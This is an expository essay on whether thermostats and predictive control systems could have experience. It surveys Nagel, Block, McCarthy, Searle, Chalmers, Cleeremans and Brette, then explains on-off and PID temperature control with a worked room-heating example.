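# Whether Predictive Control Systems Have Experience, and Criteria for Sensation in Simple Devices

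## What it would mean for a device to feel something

A control system measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a chosen value. A household thermostat does this for room temperature, and the human body does it for its own temperature and blood sugar. People feel cold, and hardly anyone thinks a thermostat does, but philosophers and scientists have found it hard to say what the difference is. Some think that prediction is part of the answer, and that a system that predicts what will happen and acts on the prediction may be a better candidate for experience than one that only reacts. Assessing that idea requires a clear example of a device that only reacts, and some agreement about what it would mean for that device to feel something.

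### How a bimetal thermostat works

An older, mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded along their length. Indiana Public Media, a broadcaster, gives brass and iron as the usual pair, while the engineering association IEEE lists brass with invar (a nickel-iron alloy that barely expands) or steel with copper. The metals expand by different amounts when heated, and since neither can slide over the other, the strip bends. In a brass and iron strip, the brass shrinks more than the iron as the room cools, so the strip curls towards the brass side. If it curls far enough, it touches an electrical contact, which completes a circuit and starts the heater. As the room warms, the brass expands more than the iron, and the strip pulls away from the contact and opens the circuit. Turning the dial moves the strip relative to the contact, which changes the set point, the temperature the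 device maintains.

Many thermostats also have a short wire called an anticipator, described in UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*. While the furnace runs, current through the wire gently heats the strip, so the furnace shuts off slightly early and the house does not overshoot the set point. The strip bends according to its own temperature, which the wire raises slightly above that of the surrounding air. Despite the anticipator's name, nothing in the device calculates a future temperature.

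Such a device follows one rule. Let T be the temperature at the strip and S the set point, with a margin of one degree. The heater goes on when T falls below S − 1, goes off when T rises above S + 1, and otherwise stays as it was. Between those limits, the heater may be on or off at the same temperature, depending on which limit T crossed last, and this dependence is the device's only memory.

The thermostat is sensitive to temperature in the sense that it responds differently to different conditions, but so is a puddle that freezes. It is less clear whether the thermostat also represents the temperature or has beliefs about it. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the simplest thermostat need not represent the temperature as a number. The curve of its strip does vary with the temperature, though, and the switch depends on the curve. Some accounts of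 representation require no more than that, while others require much more. Whether the thermostat feels warmth or cold is a further question. Sensitivity to cold does not entail feeling cold, and it would take an argument to show that representing cold entails feeling cold.

### Experience, access and sentience

*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the standard account of what "feeling" means here. An organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, something it is like *for* the organism. Nagel chose bats because few people doubt that they have experience, since they are mammals, but they find their way by sonar, a sense unlike any of ours. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in the mouth, but this shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like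 for the bat. Nagel also warned that the English phrase "what it is like" is misleading. He used it to mean how things are for the subject, not what the experience resembles.

Philosophers say that a device has phenomenal experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that device. A sensation is phenomenal experience of a stimulus, such as feeling cold. For a thermostat, the question is whether there is anything it is like for the device when its temperature-sensing strip is cold. Imagining oneself in the thermostat's place can't answer this, because it shows only what being there would be like for a person. Nagel made the same point about imagining oneself as a bat.

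Ned Block (1996), in *On A Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, in Nagel's sense that there is something it is like to have it. Information is access-conscious when it is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, quotes Block's fuller 1995 definition, which requires a representation of the state's content to be poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for rational control of action and speech. "Poised" means, roughly, that the system is disposed to use the content in these ways, whether or not it is currently doing so.

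Block's main example was blindsight. Patients with this condition report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess about objects there, they often guess correctly. Their brains must therefore carry some information about the objects, but they cannot use it to guide action as sighted people do. Some researchers concluded that the function of phenomenal consciousness is to let information guide action. Block objected that patients are neither phenomenally nor access conscious of stimuli in the blind field, so we cannot tell from the case which kind of consciousness lets information guide action. Guiding action is an obvious function of the mechanisms behind access consciousness, and the researchers had attributed it to phenomenal consciousness without argument.

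A thermostat lacks access consciousness on Block's definition, because it does not reason or speak, and its one piece of information, the bend in the strip, can only move a switch. The definition leaves open whether the thermostat has phenomenal experience. Block's warning also applies to more sophisticated devices. Evidence that a controller uses its measurements well, stores them, or draws on them for many purposes is, by itself, evidence only about access.

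Some authors use "sentience" for phenomenal experience of any kind, while others reserve it for experience with valence, meaning experience that feels good or bad, as pleasure and pain do. A creature that felt warmth as neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and felt nothing else, would be sentient only in the broad sense. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a creature and still disagree about whether it is sentient. The narrow sense matters in ethics because many ethicists tie moral standing to the capacity to suffer.

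### The early debate concerned belief

The thermostat entered the philosophy of mind as an example of a machine that might have beliefs; David Chalmers's argument about its experience came later. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. He gave six reasons why one might want to do so, and he had computer programs in mind, including programs whose complete text is known:

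- An observer usually cannot see a program's momentary state directly, and beliefs and goals may be the readiest way to express what the observer does know.
- A full simulation of the program and its surroundings may be far too slow, or the facts needed to run it may be missing.
- Talk of beliefs can yield general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would give.
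- A structure of beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the program's text.
- It is probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults.
- It may be the best way to state how one program differs from another.

All of these, McCarthy said, are epistemological reasons. They concern the limits on what people can find out and work out about a machine.

McCarthy claimed much less for thermostats than his critics sometimes suggest. Engineers understand a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs, and he admitted that he used the example partly as a provocation, though its simplicity also made it useful. He wrote B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and asked what makes one assignment of beliefs better than another. A good assignment is consistent, changes sensibly with new observations, makes the machine's behaviour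 look reasonable given its goals, and includes no more beliefs than the behaviour requires. The last criterion rules out assigning any beliefs to a stone. The thermostat gets three, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", along with the goal that the room should be OK. It gets no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs, and McCarthy saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold". He found a small practical benefit in this description, which is that the same three beliefs apply to all thermostats even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms.

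McCarthy noted that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had published very similar views in 1971. Dennett proposed treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If this method reliably predicts more than we could have predicted without it, he held, the thing has beliefs in the only sense that matters. A lectern fails this test because saying that it wants to stay put adds nothing to what we already knew. A thermostat barely passes. Dennett stressed how little content its "beliefs" have. The same switch connected to a float in a tank would regulate the water level instead, so little besides the wiring makes its states about temperature. He saw a very long series of enrichments between a thermostat and a person, with no point at which real belief suddenly begins.

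John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs. He regarded talk of a thermostat "perceiving" changes in temperature as a metaphor, one that comes naturally because tools are extensions of human purposes. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and a theory that denies this fact is thereby refuted. He acknowledged that he was asserting this, not arguing for it. But he asked readers to consider what it would take to establish that a piece of metal on the wall had real beliefs, which have content and truth conditions and can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If thermostats have beliefs, he thought, then so do telephones and adding machines, the mind is everywhere, and artificial intelligence can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from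 livers.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy fairly replied that not all machinery has beliefs. He held that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them is the best way to describe its state. A thermostat sometimes qualifies, as when one tells a child that a candle held under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared including thermostats in a theory of belief to including 0 and 1 among the numbers, although nobody would need numbers if sets never had more than one member. His reply narrows the class of believers but doesn't answer Searle's deeper complaint that a thing doesn't have a mind just because an observer finds it useful to say so.

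Suppose, however, that one side had won outright. The question of feeling would still be open. McCarthy's reasons concern the convenience of a description, and where he discussed consciousness he explained awareness itself as belief in certain sentences, so that what it is like to be in a state never came up. Dennett's test, likewise, is a test of predictability. Nagel had already observed that one could ascribe functional states, or states such as belief, to robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing. (He allowed that such robots might be impossible, but thought that merely analysing the concept of experience could not show it.)

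Searle's Chinese Room argument, even if correct, would not settle whether a device can feel anything. It imagines a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for matching symbols. Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support his later move from understanding to consciousness. A program might perhaps understand without being conscious. A robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language, and a device might feel warmth without having beliefs.

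### What the general positions on mind imply

Whether someone thinks a device could feel depends a good deal on their general view of the mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, or how it links inputs, outputs and other states. On this view, a device of any material could feel if it had the right organisation. The dispute is over how much organisation is enough, and most functionalists would require far more than a thermostat's strip and switch.

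Searle's position, biological naturalism, holds that brain processes cause experience. It also holds that an artefact would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's to have experience, and that running a program is not enough to give it those powers. Searle left open whether some other chemistry could have them, but there is no sign that a bimetallic strip or a microchip does.

Panpsychists think that experience, in some very simple form, is a basic and widespread feature of matter. If they are right, the metal in a thermostat may involve some sort of experience, but it does not follow that the thermostat as a whole has any, let alone that it feels cold.

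Illusionists hold that phenomenal experience, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist, and they try to explain why people are so sure they have it. On this view, the question about a device is whether it has anything like the mechanisms that produce this conviction in humans, and a thermostat has nothing like them.

### Kinds of criteria, and the limits of behaviour

People who propose a test for experience do not always make clear what passing or failing it would show. A necessary criterion is one that anything with experience must meet. "Only living things feel" is an example. If true, it rules out every thermostat but leaves open whether bacteria feel. A sufficient criterion is one that guarantees experience in anything that meets it, as in "whatever predicts the results of its own actions feels". Sufficient criteria risk overgeneration, which means they may apply to systems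 that their own defenders think have no experience. Searle's complaint about telephones and adding machines was the same kind of objection, made about belief.

Meeting an evidential criterion makes experience more likely but does not prove it. A dog that licks an injured paw, keeps its weight off it and seeks out painkillers gives some reason to think it is in pain. A feature F is evidence of experience E when P(E | F) is greater than P(E), which is true exactly when F is more likely in a system that has experience than in one that doesn't. The same behaviour can therefore be good evidence in one system and worthless in another, depending on what else could have produced it.

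A thermostat's behaviour is weak evidence that it feels anything, because the unequal expansion of two metals accounts for every click of the switch. The switch would click at the same moments whether or not the device had feelings. Searle argued similarly that we would be right to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned how to account for its behaviour without that assumption. People with blindsight can respond correctly to a stimulus without reporting any experience of it. A lack of behaviour does not show a lack of feeling either, since a person who is fully paralysed may feel a great deal.

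A complete mechanical explanation of a thermostat's behaviour would not prove that it feels nothing. Neuroscience may one day explain every human movement in terms of cells and chemistry, and people would still feel. Such an explanation means that behaviour is no longer evidence for experience, but it is not evidence against experience. As Searle pointed out, we attribute experience to apes and dogs because of their behaviour and also because they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin, a similarity that a thermostat lacks.

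More elaborate behaviour does not by itself settle whether a device feels something. On a given day, a bimetal strip, a chip that looks up the temperature in a table and a controller that computes the next hour's temperatures could all switch the same heater at the same moments. Anyone who thinks that only the controller might feel something is making a claim about what goes on inside it.

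## Arguments over whether a thermostat has experience

The philosopher David Chalmers brought the thermostat into the debate about experience in a reply to Dan Lloyd, another philosopher, who had proposed simple artificial neural networks as models of conscious experience. One of Lloyd's examples was NETtalk, which converts written English into speech sounds. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why anyone who accepts such models should stop at networks. A thermostat, like a small network, takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. He suggested that if we can learn about consciousness from a model with five units, we should also learn something from a model with one.

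Chalmers then argued, partly in jest, that a thermostat meets Lloyd's own conditions. By Chalmers's account, Lloyd required the world as the system registers it to share some structure with the world as we experience it. NETtalk registers distinctions that matter in English pronunciation, and a thermostat registers the distinction between hot and cold. Lloyd also stressed that many units in a network jointly carry each item of information, and that the same units carry many items at once. A thermostat does neither, but Chalmers doubted that experience requires this. He imagined a creature so badly injured that it could experience only the distinction between hot and cold, and held that it would still have experience. The example removes the creature's other distinctions but leaves the rest of its brain in place, so it supports the claim that an experience can have very simple content, not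 the stronger claim that a very simple system can have one.

### What remains when the stricter criteria fail

Chalmers concluded that it is very hard to say what kind of processing experience requires. The ability to report an experience is too strict a requirement, since dogs and cats seem to have experiences but do not report them. Introspection, or thinking about one's own mental states, also seems too strict. People experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences, and a dog might see well without having a concept of seeing. In Chalmers's view, introspection belongs to reflective consciousness, or awareness of one's own mind. A creature could have primary consciousness, and experience the world, without introspecting.

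Some people hold that experience appears once a system is complex enough. Chalmers objected that complexity never explains anything by itself. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it. Anyone who claims that consciousness also requires complexity still has to say what the complexity makes possible, and the answer would be the criterion for experience we were looking for.

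Chalmers considered the processes that give rise to experience in people, such as those behind colour vision, and two features seemed essential to him. The processes discriminate between things, and they make the result available to the whole system for controlling its behaviour. A thermostat does both in a small way, since its strip distinguishes cold from warm and the difference controls a heater. He concluded that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

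He was right to be cautious, because he had shown only that some criteria are not necessary for experience. If a dog has experience without reporting it, then report is not necessary, but it does not follow that whatever a dog shares with a thermostat is sufficient. The argument also depends on how we read "available to the whole system". In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers describes the availability that accompanies human experience as direct access by central systems, which use the information widely in controlling behaviour. A thermostat has no central systems and only one use for its information. If we relax the requirement until a thermostat meets it, people with blindsight seem to meet it too when they guess correctly, so a reading strict enough to exclude blindsight would probably exclude thermostats.

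Chalmers also denied that finding experience in a simple device would explain it. Lloyd had conceded that NETtalk feels nothing and is only a model of experience. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk has experience, because a model has to explain the thing it models. A network can show how a system draws distinctions and acts on them, but not why drawing distinctions should feel like anything. That would remain unexplained even if the network, or a thermostat, did feel something. Such models can describe the structure of experience only if we assume that it matches the structure of the processing. He thought adding units would not help, because a larger network would still model only processing. By the same reasoning, a device that predicts would not explain experience, even if prediction turned out to be a reliable sign of it.

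### The descent from humans to thermostats

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers gives a fuller argument based on the notion of information in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In this sense, a system carries information when it is in one of several possible states and the difference between those states has further effects. The states need not be about anything. In a bimetal thermostat, many slightly different curves of the strip leave the contact open, so they count as one state, and the curves that close it count as another. Chalmers's thermostat also controls cooling, so it has three states, for heating, cooling and doing nothing.

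Chalmers proposes that information has two aspects, one physical and one phenomenal, and his main example is colour. Human colour experiences vary along three dimensions, and the brain's processing of colour varies along three corresponding dimensions, so the two share an abstract structure. He also considers why people describe their experiences as they do. The brain's central processes have access only to a colour's position in this three-dimensional space, not to wavelengths of light or the firing rates of neurons. A system like that could report that red and green differ in quality but could not say what the difference is, and people are in much the same position. Chalmers reasons that if information explains why we make these judgements, it may also be the basis of experience.

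If all information has a phenomenal aspect, a thermostat has three phenomenal states, each different from the others and without further structure. Chalmers compares them to a visual field that is all black, all white or all grey, but says this comparison is much too rich, since a thermostat's states would have neither the extent of a visual field nor the character of human colours. We could know how many states there were and that they differed, but we probably could not imagine what they were like.

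To make the idea that a thermostat could have experience seem less strange, Chalmers moves step by step from humans to simpler systems. Few people doubt that dogs have experience, and there is not much more reason to doubt it of mice, which may lack self-consciousness but make many perceptual distinctions. He applies the same reasoning to lizards, fish and slugs. If experience disappeared somewhere along this series while perception continued, it would have to vanish all at once or fade faster than perception. In the first case, one creature would have a rich inner life and its slightly simpler neighbour would have none. In the second, some animals would perceive a great deal and experience very little of it. Chalmers finds both unlikely. He thinks it more natural that experience becomes simpler as perception does, and that the simplest perceiver, which might be something like a thermostat,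 has the simplest experience.

Chalmers also thinks it would be odd if a system with n elements had no experience and a system with n + 1 elements had some. We can treat baldness as a matter of degree because no deep fact settles how many hairs a bald person may have, but he thinks there must be a fact about whether a system has experience. He also regards experience as a fundamental property, like mass or charge, and the other fundamental properties occur everywhere, in simple things as well as complex ones.

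He argues that most of the reasons people give for dismissing the idea would count equally against brains having experience. A complete mechanical explanation of a thermostat is no more reason to deny it experience than a complete explanation of the brain would be. People can build a thermostat without adding consciousness as an ingredient, but they also produce children that way. Nobody can find a subject of experience inside a thermostat, but there is no little person inside the brain either. If there is a subject, it is associated with the whole system.

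### What Chalmers asserts and what he leaves open

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, John Searle (1997) overstated Chalmers's position by taking him to be committed to panpsychism. Chalmers (1997) replied in *Response to Searle* that he had explored panpsychism but remained agnostic about it.

The text of the book supports Chalmers. He asserts that every phenomenal state realises an information state that the brain also realises, but claims only that "at least some" physically realised information has a phenomenal aspect. He considers two ways of completing the principle. If all information has a phenomenal aspect, then thermostats have experience, and rocks and electrons have experience associated with them too, since a rock carries information as it expands and contracts. If only some information has one, it might have to be amplified until it has large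 effects, for instance, or take part in certain kinds of causation. Chalmers suspects that some restriction holds and that thermostats might qualify anyway, but he does not consider either question settled. He also allows that simple systems may have only "protophenomenal" properties, unfamiliar ingredients that somehow make up experience.

Chalmers firmly believes that no physical account explains experience, and that laws of nature connect physical processes to experience. In a longer web reply to Searle, he adds that he is not committed even to the two-aspect principle, which he thinks is more likely wrong than right. He claims that nobody has refuted the idea that thermostats have experience, and that anyone who calls the idea crazy should name the property that experience obviously requires and a thermostat lacks.

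### How much the descent shows

Searle responded to the challenge in his review. He held that an artefact would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's to have experience, and argued that nothing inside a thermostat could plausibly supply them. He added that "thermostat" does not name a kind of physical object. A bimetallic strip, a column of mercury and a person watching a thermometer can all serve as one, so there is no common mechanism in which to look for experience.

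Chalmers replied that the dispute is over whether a thermostat has enough structure for experience. If anyone knew which structure experience requires, he wrote, the mind-body problem would be half solved. Searle had remarked that we know for a fact only that creatures with certain nervous systems are conscious, which Chalmers thought a reason for agnosticism about thermostats, not for denial. Chalmers is right that Searle does not identify the missing structure. The variety of thermostats is not a serious problem for Chalmers either, since he holds that experience depends on organisation, which different materials can share. But not knowing where a boundary lies is not evidence that there is none. Before anyone understood why only some materials conduct electricity, it would have been a mistake to infer that all of them conduct a little in the same way.

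Chalmers's argument also depends on how he ranks the systems. He orders them by how many distinctions each one makes, and on that scale a thermostat differs from a mouse only in degree. But a mouse also learns, remembers, moves, stays alive and coordinates many senses and actions. Experience might depend on one of these abilities, in which case a boundary between mouse and thermostat would not be arbitrary, even if we could not say which creature was closest to it. The worry that experience would have to appear between n and n + 1 elements has force only if the added element is just more of the same, and it may not be, since a single wire can turn a chain into a loop and a single component can give a device its first memory.

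The claim that experience should not fade while perception continues is fairly persuasive for mice and fish, which plainly perceive. It supports the view that a thermostat has experience only if registering temperature is a simple form of perception, and someone who doubts that a thermostat feels anything will probably doubt that too.

Most ordinary brain processing poses a further difficulty for the unrestricted version, because it distinguishes between inputs and has effects but appears to go on without experience. Chalmers answers that, on this version, such processing may have experience that belongs to another subject inside the same head. That answer is consistent, but it makes the unrestricted version almost impossible to test, because every apparent case of processing without experience becomes a case of experience that nobody can report.

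In *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* (2018), the philosopher Catherine Wilson holds that consciousness is an adaptation of animals that move and protect themselves. Feeling pain is useful to a creature that can get away from what hurts it. Corals cannot get away, so she doubts that they feel pain. She also argues that a person whose behaviour was no more flexible than a thermostat's would reasonably count as unconscious, and she compares denying that thermostats are conscious to denying that corpses are. She admits that this account is incomplete.

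Wilson herself points out a gap in the argument from usefulness. Weight is good for animals because it keeps them on the ground, but natural selection did not produce it, since everything with mass has weight. If experience is fundamental, as Chalmers supposes, it could be like weight, and selection would then have shaped animal experience without creating it. Wilson's proposal still weakens the descent because it gives one intelligible place where the series might stop. The descent shows that no boundary is known and that some proposed boundaries are arbitrary. To conclude that a thermostat feels, one must also accept the series' assumption that making distinctions is what matters for experience.

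### Knowing and caring

In 2011, the psychologist Axel Cleeremans answered Chalmers's challenge by arguing that a thermostat is sensitive to temperature but not aware of it, because it does not know that it is sensitive and does not care whether the room is hot or cold. He thinks that such knowing and caring are part of what experience is, and that a system acquires both by learning.

Cleeremans considers even a Venus flytrap sensitive, since it responds to movement on its leaves. A more sophisticated example of sensitivity is a network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Hinton trained it on statements about two families, one English and one Italian, so that when given "Maria" and "wife", it would produce "Roberto". The input used a separate unit for each person, and nothing in it marked anyone's nationality. After training, some internal units nevertheless distinguished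 the English people from the Italians. Cleeremans grants that the network is sensitive to nationality but denies that it knows anything about nationality or about its own ability to detect it. The network's internal representations affect its output, but it can't use them for anything else.

He then considers a thermostat that reports its own states, constantly announcing the temperature and its decisions about the furnace. It would be easy to build, but he thinks it would certainly not be conscious, because the reporting is an extra process added to a device that works as it did before. He thinks it would go some way towards consciousness if it learned to care about certain temperatures more than others.

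His demand for knowledge may bring back the introspection that Chalmers had set aside, depending on what "knowing" involves. Many writers who tie consciousness to knowledge of one's own states draw on higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* includes in this knowledge the ability to reflect on and refer to oneself, as in "It is I who see red", which would rule out most animals and perhaps human infants. The standard theory, as described in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, requires less. The higher-order thought need not itself be conscious, and having one is different from introspection, in which a person deliberately attends to a mental state. Chalmers accepts that higher-order thoughts may be unconscious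 but still thinks the theory fits reflective consciousness better than primary consciousness.

Cleeremans takes one of the less demanding views of what self-knowledge requires. He describes the brain's knowledge of itself as implicit and non-conceptual, and he thinks the brain acquires it unconsciously, so a dog could have it. Because this kind of knowledge doesn't require reflection, it is rather easy to build into a device. The reporting thermostat already has internal states that track its other internal states, and an engineer could also make it detect when its sensor was faulty and disregard the reading. It would then be doing something with its own representations, which is roughly what Cleeremans asks for. If it still feels nothing, most of what it lacks must be learning and caring.

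Caring raises a similar problem. If caring about the cold means feeling bad when it is cold, then caring requires experience and cannot help us find out which systems have it. If caring means only favouring some states over others, then a thermostat may already care, since it acts to keep the room at a set temperature. Cleeremans needs a meaning between these, and he tries to provide one by requiring that preferences develop through learning. But a thermostat could learn from its owner's adjustments to keep the bedroom cooler at night, and this learned preference would serve the owner and make no difference to the thermostat. Theories of need and valence address what seems to be missing, which is a way for things to go well or badly for the device itself.

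Cleeremans also objects that experience requires a subject and that a thermostat has none. Chalmers's answer that the subject is associated with the whole system applies here, but Cleeremans can reply that knowing and caring determine which whole systems are subjects. He concedes that one can imagine an agent with memories and emotional values that experiences nothing. He thinks a real agent, driven by motives it had developed for itself, would have experiences much like ours, but his thermostat examples do not establish this.

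### Frozen time, exchanged sensors and fixed actions

In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette gives three arguments against the idea that a thermostat feels, which concern time, the device's sensor and its actions. He does not think that intuition can settle the question, and he rejects the view that biology has already shown that only brains feel.

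Brette illustrates his point about time with a scene from the television series *Bewitched*. Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes until she twitches it again, when they carry on, unaware that anything happened. Brette thinks it is clear that they experienced nothing while frozen, since no time passed for them. He argues that a thermostat is frozen in the same way while it stays in its "cold" state, so it cannot experience anything during that time.

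The better reason to think the frozen people felt nothing is that every process in their brains had stopped. That they notice no gap is not quite enough, because people also forget things they did experience. In a thermostat, by contrast, the strip keeps bending between clicks, and the contact opens and closes many times a day. Brette's argument therefore counts against experience during a fixed state, but leaves open the possibility of brief experience at each change. Chalmers had asked in his book whether a thermostat could have experience in a constant state or only while changing. He did not know the answer, though he shared the intuition that experience requires some activity.

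Change alone can't be enough for experience, because then a puddle would have experience whenever it froze. Brette requires change in structure through time. Human experience suggests why that might matter, since hearing a melody involves retaining the notes that came just before. A bimetal thermostat retains only which temperature limit it crossed last, so even if it had a brief experience at each click, that would not be part of a longer one. Brette leaves open whether the thermostat and the room, considered as one changing system, might have experience.

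The argument about sensors is that if the thermostat's temperature sensor were replaced with another sensor, or with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work the same way. Only an outside observer can connect the device's states with temperature, so the argument concludes that the device cannot be conscious of temperature. Dennett made a similar point about belief, using a thermostat whose switch could equally regulate the water in a tank.

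If a thermostat could not have experience because the source of its signals can be exchanged, then at first sight brains could not have it either. Brette says that the brain only ever deals with neural signals and never with the things in the world that cause them. Sam N, a reader of his post, objected that an electric current applied to the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light. The person has an experience even though the signal has an artificial source.

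A more modest version of the argument survives. Brette shows at most that a thermostat's states are not about temperature from its own point of view, and a system might have experience without experiencing temperature. Chalmers does not need them to be about temperature, since the information he has in mind need not be about anything. When Searle complained that such information exists only relative to observers, Chalmers replied that there are objective facts about which information a system realises. That seems right for the strip and the contact, since whether one moves the other does not depend on anyone's interpretation. (Brette aims the same complaint at integrated information theory, whose defenders, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, deny that it uses Shannon's notion.)

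Brains also differ from thermostats in how they respond when their sensory input is replaced. If random noise replaced the signals from a person's eyes, turning the head would no longer shift the scene, and the person would notice at once. Brette suggests that a brain builds models of its sensory signals and of how they relate to its actions, as scientists build models from observations and experiments. If a random number generator replaced a thermostat's sensor, the heater would no longer affect the signal, but nothing in the thermostat could register the change. The sensor argument therefore distinguishes thermostats from brains only when combined with Brette's point about action.

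Brette imagines a tiny scientist living inside the thermostat, who sees one signal with two values and tries to work out the laws of this world. In an ordinary thermostat, the heater is on whenever the signal indicates cold and off otherwise. To find out what heating does, the scientist would have to compare cold periods with the heater on to cold periods with it off, but the heater is never off when the signal indicates cold. Brette calls such a thermostat "locked-in". The margin around the set point makes no difference, because the position of the contact is both the only signal and the action.

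Now suppose that the scientist can decide when to heat. The signal changes some time after the heating starts, and when the heating stops, the time the signal takes to change back depends on how long the heating lasted. With enough memory to compare these intervals, the scientist could discover laws that amount to a concept of temperature. A device that sometimes switched the heater on or off at random and recorded what followed could gather the same evidence, so the scientist does not need free will in any deep sense.

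Another objection, suggested by the word "locked-in", is that a system can have experience without currently being able to act. Searle had drawn attention to patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, who can be so completely paralysed that doctors take them for brain-dead while they remain fully conscious. Brette could reply that such patients have years of action behind them, and that their brains still hold what they learned from it. The requirement would then be about what a system has learned, and it would be harder to apply to a creature that had never moved. Brette also describes only what the world of a conscious thermostat would contain, and says explicitly that this does not tell us how it would feel. A device that learned what its heater does would have a richer world in this sense, but we would still have to ask whether it experienced that world.

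Cleeremans and Brette have between them named four things that a thermostat lacks:

- Extension in time. A device that stored the last hour's temperatures and used them would have more of this than a thermostat, though a stored record might not give it an experience that lasts.
- A grasp of what its actions do. A thermostat turns on the heater without registering that heating changes the signal. A device could learn this by varying its actions and recording the results.
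- Knowledge of its own states. The reporting thermostat has a rudimentary form of this, and Cleeremans still denies that it is conscious.
- A stake in the outcome. A thermostat works to restore its set point, but nothing goes well or badly for it when the room is cold. Of the four, this is the hardest to specify without mentioning feeling.

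## How reactive and predictive controllers work

More advanced controllers commonly have two things that a thermostat lacks: a usable record of the past and a model of what their own actions do. Engineers added these to get steadier temperatures and lower bills, without considering experience. The example of an imaginary room illustrates what each design contributes.

Suppose the air outside is at 5 °C. The room loses 0.1 °C per hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside, and the heater adds 3 °C per hour at full power. If T is the room's temperature and u is the heater's output as a fraction of full power, then

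dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5) + 3u

where dT/dt is the rate at which the temperature changes, in degrees per hour. At 20 °C the room loses 1.5 °C per hour, so it cools at that rate with the heater off and warms at the same rate with the heater on. The rates hardly change within a degree of 20 °C, and treating them as constant makes the arithmetic easy.

### On-off switching

Engineers call the bimetal thermostat an on-off controller. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* notes that almost all domestic thermostats work this way, and that the gap between the two switching temperatures stops noise in the reading from switching the heater. Suppose the heater comes on at 19.5 °C and goes off at 20.5 °C. If its heat reached the room at once, the temperature would rise and fall between those limits, taking 40 minutes each way.

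Real heating is slower, because a boiler and its radiators have to warm up and later cool down. Suppose every change in the heater takes 20 minutes to affect the room. The heater comes on when the room cools to 19.5 °C, but the room keeps cooling at 1.5 °C per hour for another 20 minutes and reaches 19 °C. When the room warms again, the heater goes off at 20.5 °C but the temperature keeps rising to 21 °C, so the delay makes the room vary by 2 °C instead of 1 °C.

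NetLogo's *Thermostat*, a classroom simulation, has a delay of this kind, and its notes suggest switching the heater before the temperature reaches the goal. In the imaginary room, a device could keep the temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C by switching the heater on as the temperature falls through 20 °C and off as it rises through 20 °C. This device needs to detect whether the temperature is rising or falling, but it does not compute a future temperature. Its designer made that calculation once, by working out how far the room drifts in 20 minutes, and chose the switching points to suit.

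### PID control and the extrapolated trend

On-off control also overreacts. As the textbook chapter *Introduction* explains, a small change in the error can move the output across its whole range, which is why the temperature oscillates. A proportional controller instead sets the output in proportion to the error e, which is the set point minus the measured temperature:

u = Ke

If K is 1 per degree, the heater reaches full power when the room is one degree too cold. If we ignore the delay for now, a room with a set point of 20 °C settles at about 19.5 °C. It cannot settle at 20 °C because the error there would be zero, so the heater would be off and the room would cool. The room stops cooling only when the error is large enough for the heater to replace the heat being lost.

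Integral control removes this shortfall by adding up the error over time. While the room is too cold, the sum grows and the heater's output rises with it, so the output can settle only when the error is zero. By then, the accumulated sum supplies the half power that the room needs at 20 °C. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds a further term for how fast the error is changing:

u = K(e + (1/Ti)∫e dt + Td·de/dt)

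The engineer chooses the times Ti and Td. The sum e + Td·de/dt is what the error will be after a time Td if it keeps changing at its present rate. For example, if the room is at 19.8 °C and cooling at 1.5 °C per hour, the present error is 0.2 degrees, and a controller with Td set to 20 minutes acts on a predicted error of 0.7 degrees. The controller predicts the error by extending a straight line from the latest readings, without using any information about the heater, the walls or the weather.

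Most industrial controllers don't use even this simple form of prediction. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID algorithms. But the name also covers PI controllers, which have the derivative term switched off and make no prediction. In a survey of over 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of controllers were PI, 3.7% were full PID and 1.9% used something more advanced. Extrapolation amplifies measurement noise, and it has large benefits mainly where the controller can safely respond strongly to errors. Temperature control is often such a case, because temperature sensors have little noise.

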